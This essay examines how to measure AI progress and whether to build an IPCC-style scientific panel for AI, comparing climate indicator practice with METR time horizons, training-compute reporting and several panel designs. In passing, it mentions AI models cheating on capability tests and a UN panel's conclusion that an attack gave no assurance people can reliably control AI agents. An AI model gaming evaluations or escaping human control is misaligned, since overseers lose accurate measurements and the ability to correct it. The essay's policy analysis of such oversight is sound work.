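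AI may also speed up its own development. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's finding that capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Thezvi says the case is clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Climate has feedbacks too, such as melting ice that exposes darker water, but scientists can measure how much extra sunlight the water absorbs. METR's range is too wide for a government to know whether to expect a modest acceleration or a very large one.

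### Joining old tests to new ones

Researchers can keep a series going by running the same models on old and new tests. Epoch's index does this with many benchmarks at once. METR put very different groups of tasks on one scale using the time they take people, from software steps of a few seconds to research problems that take an expert eight hours.

Each join can introduce an error. If a series changes tests five times, and each change adds an independent error of about 20%, the mismatch between the oldest and newest values will typically be about 50%. An error of that size is tolerable when the quantity has grown a thousandfold, but it is too large for judging whether growth has sped up since last year. Researchers also need the old models for the overlap, but developers withdraw them.

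Linking can't correct for scores that come from different test conditions. Whoever adds ARC-AGI-3 to an index must decide whether to count Astra's score as 62.7% or 99.9%, and the choice would affect Astra's place in the ranking. A better index also couldn't have settled which of Sol's three horizons was right.

### Shorter reports, more often

In October 2025, nine months after the first full safety report, its leaders published a short update. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models had gone from a recent novelty to an everyday tool in that time. The length of tasks that the best systems completed in half of their attempts had risen from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August.

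Such updates help more when they come often and when their evidence is recent at publication. The evidence is most out of date just before a new edition.

| Time between editions | Age of evidence at publication | Error factor, doubling every 4 months | Error factor, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 months | 11 | 4 |
| 6 months | 2 months | 4 | 2.2 |
| 3 months | 1 month | 2 | 1.5 |

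Publishing quarterly rather than yearly removes most of the error, but reviewers would have weeks instead of months to find mistakes like the contradictory compute projections in the February 2026 report. An easier improvement is to give the measurement date and a range of growth rates beside each number. A minister who read "2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, doubling every four to seven months" could have worked out that the February figure was probably between four and six and a half hours.

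### How climate scientists update between IPCC reports

Climate scientists have a milder form of the same problem. In 2021 the IPCC put human-caused warming at 1.07 °C for 2010–2019. Forster and colleagues estimate 1.24 °C for 2016–2025, so the IPCC's figure is about 14% too low for the recent climate.

Forster's team started the Indicators of Global Climate Change in 2023 to fill the gap. It publishes twelve sets of indicators every year, from emissions to sea level, using more than 40 global datasets. According to EU Reporter, over 70 scientists from 17 countries contributed to the 2026 edition. The journal received the paper on 14 April, opened it for discussion nine days later and published it on 11 June.

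The team can work so quickly because it keeps as closely as possible to the methods of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment, changing them only when new data or better techniques require it. Readers can therefore attribute differences between editions mostly to changes in the climate. Anyone writing an AI update has no such methods to follow, and may find that the benchmarks in the last edition are already saturated.

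Climate figures can depend on definitions too. Forster and colleagues put greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 at 56.3 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, while national inventories add up to 45.7 billion, about 19% less. Most of the gap comes from forests that grow faster because the air contains more CO2. Governments count this growth on managed land as a human removal of CO2, while the scientists treat it as natural. By comparison, the choice of scoring rule changed METR's figure for Sol's horizon by a factor of 24 or more.

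The yearly indicators still depend on other people's measurements. Forster and colleagues warn that political and funding decisions threaten the ocean and satellite observations they need to calculate the energy imbalance.

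## Which parts of the climate model could be built for AI?

Forster's team can update its climate indicators every year because others take the measurements and the IPCC has already settled most of the methods. Proposals for AI are mostly about a panel of experts and contain much less on who should take the measurements.

### Designs for a panel

Suleyman and Schmidt proposed their 2023 panel because they thought lawmakers lacked a basic understanding of AI. They wanted computer scientists to run it "rather than political appointees or diplomats". In the fuller version, Suleyman and colleagues limited the panel to safety and security and gave it no regulatory powers. It would protect companies' intellectual property so that they felt comfortable sharing detailed information. If a company refused full access, the panel would gather whatever was public.

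This design was modeled on the IPCC but left out government approval. Governments find it awkward to deny IPCC findings because they have approved them. The design also relied on companies to report voluntarily. Three years later Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the proposal, was still negotiating over what outside evaluators could publish.

In 2024, Pouget and colleagues, a group brought together by the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford institute, argued that no single body could be inclusive, fast and rigorous at once, and proposed two. The UN would produce reports over several years, with governments deeply involved. These would cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, to give countries mainly worried about missing out a reason to take part. Independent academics would write a separate report at least once a year on the risks of the most advanced systems, and governments would do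 little more than endorse its questions. The two bodies could share advisers, but the academics would publish without waiting for the UN.

Finding a host for the yearly report was harder. Pouget and colleagues thought the network of national AI safety institutes had the expertise but left out most of the world. The OECD had long produced yearly technical reports, but could hardly include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from many countries, was independent and inclusive but often had to raise money project by project.

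The UN then created a panel of experts that reports every year and doesn't need governments to approve its text. This was close to the opposite of what Pouget and colleagues had advised. They had warned that a scientist-led UN process could pay too little attention to AI's risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. There are now two fast reports by experts, but no slower one that governments have approved.

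Before the UN made that choice, *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) set out a plan that aimed to combine speed and approval in one body. The plan, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, has a council of 40 governments, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government would write a yearly report. Four working groups would supply material on capabilities and risks, effects on society, access to AI, and sustainable development. Each group could include up to three people with ties to industry.

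Any government on the council could add a footnote of dissent to the yearly report, but changing the text would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. A single country couldn't hold up a sentence the way it can at the IPCC. But 14 countries could block the whole report, because approving it would also take 27 votes. And 27 countries could overrule the scientists on a question of fact, which IPCC authors can usually prevent.

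The 153 UN members outside the Oxford council would have no vote. Most IPCC members also take little part in approvals, but any of them can object, which those 153 countries couldn't do.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* would give AI researchers the job of building consensus. The conference would start with inexpensive trials, such as a year-round working group, a track for papers that weigh conflicting evidence, and debates with surveys before and after. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, so a survey could show how opinion in the field is divided, which a consensus statement tends to hide. However, the conference depends heavily on funding from AI companies. The paper acknowledges this and suggests that it could be managed much as NeurIPS manages reviewers' conflicts of interest.

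### Approval or speed?

Reviewing an IPCC draft gives governments a chance to change its wording. Hughes and colleagues describe how the officials who review it also build expertise and start to feel that the result is partly theirs. Some developing countries also rely on IPCC reports because they can't afford large assessments of their own.

| Design | Who has the last word | What governments do | Time between reports |
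|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, on the summary | Approve the outline, comment on drafts, approve the summary | 5–7 years |
| Carnegie plan, UN report | Governments and scientists together | Much the same as at the IPCC | Several years |
| Oxford plan | 27 of 40 elected governments | Approve the experts and the report | 1 year |
| Carnegie plan, expert report | Independent academics | Endorse the questions, at most | 1 year or less |
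| International AI Safety Report | Its chair | Nominate advisers, who comment | About 1 year |
| UN AI panel | Its 40 experts | Appointed the members | About 1 year |
| NeurIPS plan | AI researchers | Nothing | 1 year |

Experts largely control the text of both existing AI reports. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) notes that critics and supporters were quick to call the UN panel an "IPCC for AI", but the nickname is misleading about who controls the text.

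This was a deliberate choice. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some influence over the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed this, and the two sides settled for a vague resolution. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. Governments thereby agreed to create the panel, but not to accept its findings.

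There is a strong case for working faster than the IPCC. Even if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles only every seven months, it would grow more than a thousandfold over a six-year IPCC cycle. The UN panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public, whereas an IPCC special report takes years. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports the panel's conclusion that the attack gave no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents. However, the panel's briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and this one dealt with a contentious subject.

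Line-by-line approval takes only a week or two of the several years an IPCC assessment needs, so governments could probably approve a few pages on AI every year if they wanted to. The greater danger is a deadlock like the one over the IPCC's timetable, because a yearly report that arrives two years late is of little use.

Kari De Pryck, who studies the IPCC, suggested a compromise at one of the discussions held by Hughes and colleagues. Governments would approve the outline and review the drafts, but the authors would have the final say. This would suit the UN panel well, especially if it published its replies to governments' comments. Delegates could not delete charts they disliked, and the public replies would make it hard for governments that had objected to claim they had not been consulted.

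### Should there be a panel at all?

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that campaigns against regulation, thinks the IPCC is a bad model. It argues in Forbes' *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* that IPCC reports exaggerate the dangers of climate change, that scientists feel pressure to conform, and that governments can fill author teams with people who share their ideology. It also fears that an AI panel could end up deciding which models companies may sell.

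The charge that the IPCC exaggerates is the easiest to test, because anyone can compare its past projections with the temperature record. The opposite charge can be tested the same way. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a 2026 workshop with 22 experts, say that IPCC reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change compared with the upper range of model projections. An AI panel would face both accusations, but with a much weaker record to check them against.

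Pressure to conform is a more serious worry, and a panel can reduce it by publishing disagreements. When the first version of Bengio's report appeared in 2024, Ireland's representative called its tone excessively negative in a short published dissent. Morse and colleagues want their expert committee to include every credible position. Having scientists choose the authors, as the IPCC does, protects only partly against this pressure, because governments elect those scientists.

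Neither existing AI report can stop a company from selling a model, and Suleyman's group ruled out such powers from the start. But the fear that a panel would lead to regulation has some basis. On the day the UN panel released its brief, Secretary-General António Guterres drew attention to a call for governments to explore a new institution that would set standards, enable verification and bring countries together "when capability thresholds are crossed". Governments would have to create that institution separately, and the panel could carry on without it. Still, evidence from an advisory body can strengthen calls for regulation. People who oppose all regulation of AI will see this as a reason not to have a panel, though others may want one for that purpose.

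AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* raises two practical doubts. The UN doesn't pay panel members, which could exclude scientists from poorer countries who are already short of resources. It is also unclear whether the panel's work is meant to produce the best research on safe AI or to spread AI's benefits more evenly. A trust fund like the IPCC's would help pay for travel, but not for the time members lose from their jobs. The unclear purpose is harder to fix, and is one reason Pouget and colleagues wanted two reports.

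Jackson and colleagues support some kind of overarching assessment body but warn that governments and developers would both press it for low estimates of risk. The IPCC is already exposed to such pressure from governments because it needs consensus. AI developers have strong commercial reasons to want low estimates, and their home governments may back them for strategic reasons. The workshop's participants also saw a dilemma in choosing members. Broad participation gives a body legitimacy but lets in more parties with a stake in its findings, while a small group of specialists might not be trusted enough to get the information it needs.

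The UN panel already has this problem, since four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. One is Joelle Barral of Google DeepMind. At a UN event in September 2026, a reporter asked her about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everyone, and she replied, "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist who doesn't work for any of these companies, also criticised apocalyptic language at the event, according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Barral's remark was reasonable, but a sceptic could dismiss it because of her job. Under the Oxford plan, she could have joined a working group but not the committee that writes the report.

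A different objection is that a panel may not have enough to assess. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Trager, 2024) cautions that a commission on the most advanced AI would struggle because there is so little scientific research on it. There is more research now; one chapter of the 2026 safety report cites 281 sources. But nobody has yet made some of the measurements governments most need, so a panel could not review them.

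### A short list of variables

The institution in Guterres's statement could tell when a capability threshold had been crossed only if governments had agreed on how to measure capability. Climate scientists have a list of what to measure, called the Essential Climate Variables. None of the designs for an AI panel includes such a list, though Suleyman and colleagues came close when they asked for internationally recognised benchmarks. The table sketches what a list for AI might contain.

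| Variable | Unit | Nearest existing series | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | FLOP | Epoch AI's database | Many values are outside estimates |
| Length of tasks that the best models complete | Hours of skilled human work | METR's time horizons | Too few long tasks |
| Time between finishing a model and releasing it | Days | None | Only developers know |
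| Serious incidents | Number a year, by severity | The OECD's monitor | Depends on news coverage |
| Businesses that use AI | Percentage of firms | National surveys | Doesn't show how much they use it |

For each variable, someone has to decide how to define it, what unit to use, who reports the figure, how others check it, how soon it is published, and what happens when the method changes. Training compute and time horizons show how much work this takes.

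### Training compute

Training compute is hard to define because it is unclear which computation should count. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the first stage of training, 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10²⁵ to run another model that writes some of the training data. The total is 6, 9 or 11 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on which of these are included. Only the total that includes all three exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold used in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The record should list each amount separately so that users can add up the ones they need.

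Computation already has a unit, the FLOP, but a FLOP figure needs a note on the number format the chips used. Nvidia's H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so an outsider who estimates FLOP from chip-hours and guesses the wrong format will be off by a factor of about two.

Developers have to report the data themselves, because nobody else has all of it. They could report to a regulator or to an intermediary. Participants in the 2026 workshop pointed to American aviation, where companies were reluctant to give safety data directly to their regulator, so NASA runs the reporting system. Pouget and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could combine and anonymise companies' figures. That works less well with only a handful of developers, because each could subtract its own figure from the total to help work out the others'.

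Publishing each figure as a range would reveal less. The ranges could be 1 to 2, 2 to 5 and 5 to 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and so on. The geometric midpoint of a range would then be off by a factor of 1.6 at most. Epoch allows for a factor of about 31 in its "speculative" estimates, so even these ranges would greatly improve the record.

For an independent check, the developer could calculate compute from the model's size and training data, and the cloud company that rented out the chips could calculate it from chip-hours. Agreement between the two results would be much stronger evidence than it was for Llama 3.1, where Meta supplied all the inputs. Where a developer owns its data centres, an auditor would have to inspect the logs.

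A delay of three months after release might be a fair compromise with trade secrecy. If the compute behind frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, the newest figure would be about 30% too low, which would distort the trend very little. The keeper of the record should also store the original inputs, as NOAA does for CO2, so that it can recalculate old entries if the definition changes.

Researchers disagree about how well compute indicates risk. The NeurIPS paper describes a trade-off in which training compute is easy to measure but may be a weak indicator of risk, while data on how people use a model are a better indicator but harder to get. Compute is therefore most useful alongside a measure of what models can do.

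### Time horizons

METR has defined the time horizon and chosen its unit. The definition still needs agreed rules for conditions that can change the result, such as which software runs around the model and how to handle cheating. The record should include both the 50% and 80% horizons because they can grow at different rates.

METR could remain the main group reporting results, but a second group should test the same models using its own tasks and its own timings of people doing them. Scripps and NOAA similarly both measure CO2 on Mauna Loa. AISI has done part of this for cybersecurity tasks, though without timing people.

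The most obvious improvement is to time more people on the tasks. METR had no human times for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January 2026 suite. Suppose these 26 tasks take 15 hours on average, half of all attempts fail, and METR wants three successful times for each. It would need about 156 attempts, or 2,340 hours. At $150 an hour, that is about $350,000, roughly what Ralph Keeling had to run the Scripps CO2 programme for a year. If a single time is usually within a factor of three of the true length, the geometric mean of three independent times should usually be within a factor of about 1.9.

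The cost would keep growing, however, because researchers need longer tasks to test more capable models. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it will be eight times as long in a year, and timing people on the same number of tasks would then cost about $2.8 million. Measuring temperature, by contrast, doesn't become more expensive as the planet warms. At some point researchers would have to time fewer people or estimate the length of a long task from its parts, and either would make the record less accurate.

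Results should come out within about a month of a model's release. At the same rate of doubling, a figure one month old is about 16% too low. Jackson and colleagues say experts at the workshop generally thought a fixed schedule alone was not enough for updating risk models, and wanted important changes, such as the release of a much stronger model, to trigger updates. The same rule makes sense for testing, since an annual test could miss several generations of models.

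When the tasks change, testers could link the old and new results by running the same models on both sets of tasks. Models with downloadable parameters would suit this because anyone can store an exact copy. They would serve much the same purpose as NOAA's cylinders of reference gas. These models are usually weaker than the best closed models, so they can't calibrate the top of the scale. For that, testers would need developers to keep retired closed models available. Testers could also publish old tasks once they were too easy to be worth protecting, so that outsiders could repeat the measurements.

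### What needs a law, and what needs money?

| Element | Training compute | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Several exist; needs agreement | Exists; test conditions need agreement |
| Unit | Exists | Exists |
| Reporter | EU regulators can get the figure; publishing it needs law | Exists for released models; unreleased ones need law |
| Independent check | Needs law to open company logs | Needs money for a second set of tasks |
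| Publication delay | Needs law | Needs money for staff |
| Revision rule | Epoch records its changes; storing company inputs needs law | Exists at METR; keeping closed models needs law |

Companies could voluntarily agree to all the items marked "law", but if some later changed their minds, the resulting gaps would limit the record's usefulness. A rule on retired models could resemble the laws that require publishers to give copies of new books to a national library.

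The NeurIPS plan is probably best used for the items that need only agreement. Under the plan, researchers would settle which tests are trustworthy, what they cost to run and which quantities make good legal thresholds. A working group could attempt this within a year or two, without researchers having to agree on how dangerous AI is. Governments or foundations could pay for a second group of testers without waiting for the working group's result.

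Whoever keeps the record should not also write the assessments or help developers with their models. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about audits. AISI already comes close to combining these roles, since it publishes test results and hosts the safety report's secretariat.

The legal part wouldn't need a treaty. If the EU changed its law so that the AI Office published each model's training compute as a range, the figures would cover every new general-purpose model sold in Europe, and officials in Kenya could use them as easily as officials in France. A developer could avoid disclosure by keeping a model out of Europe, but disclosing a range seems a minor burden compared with losing access to such a large market. The EU would find it much harder to get figures for models that companies never release, which may include some of the most capable.
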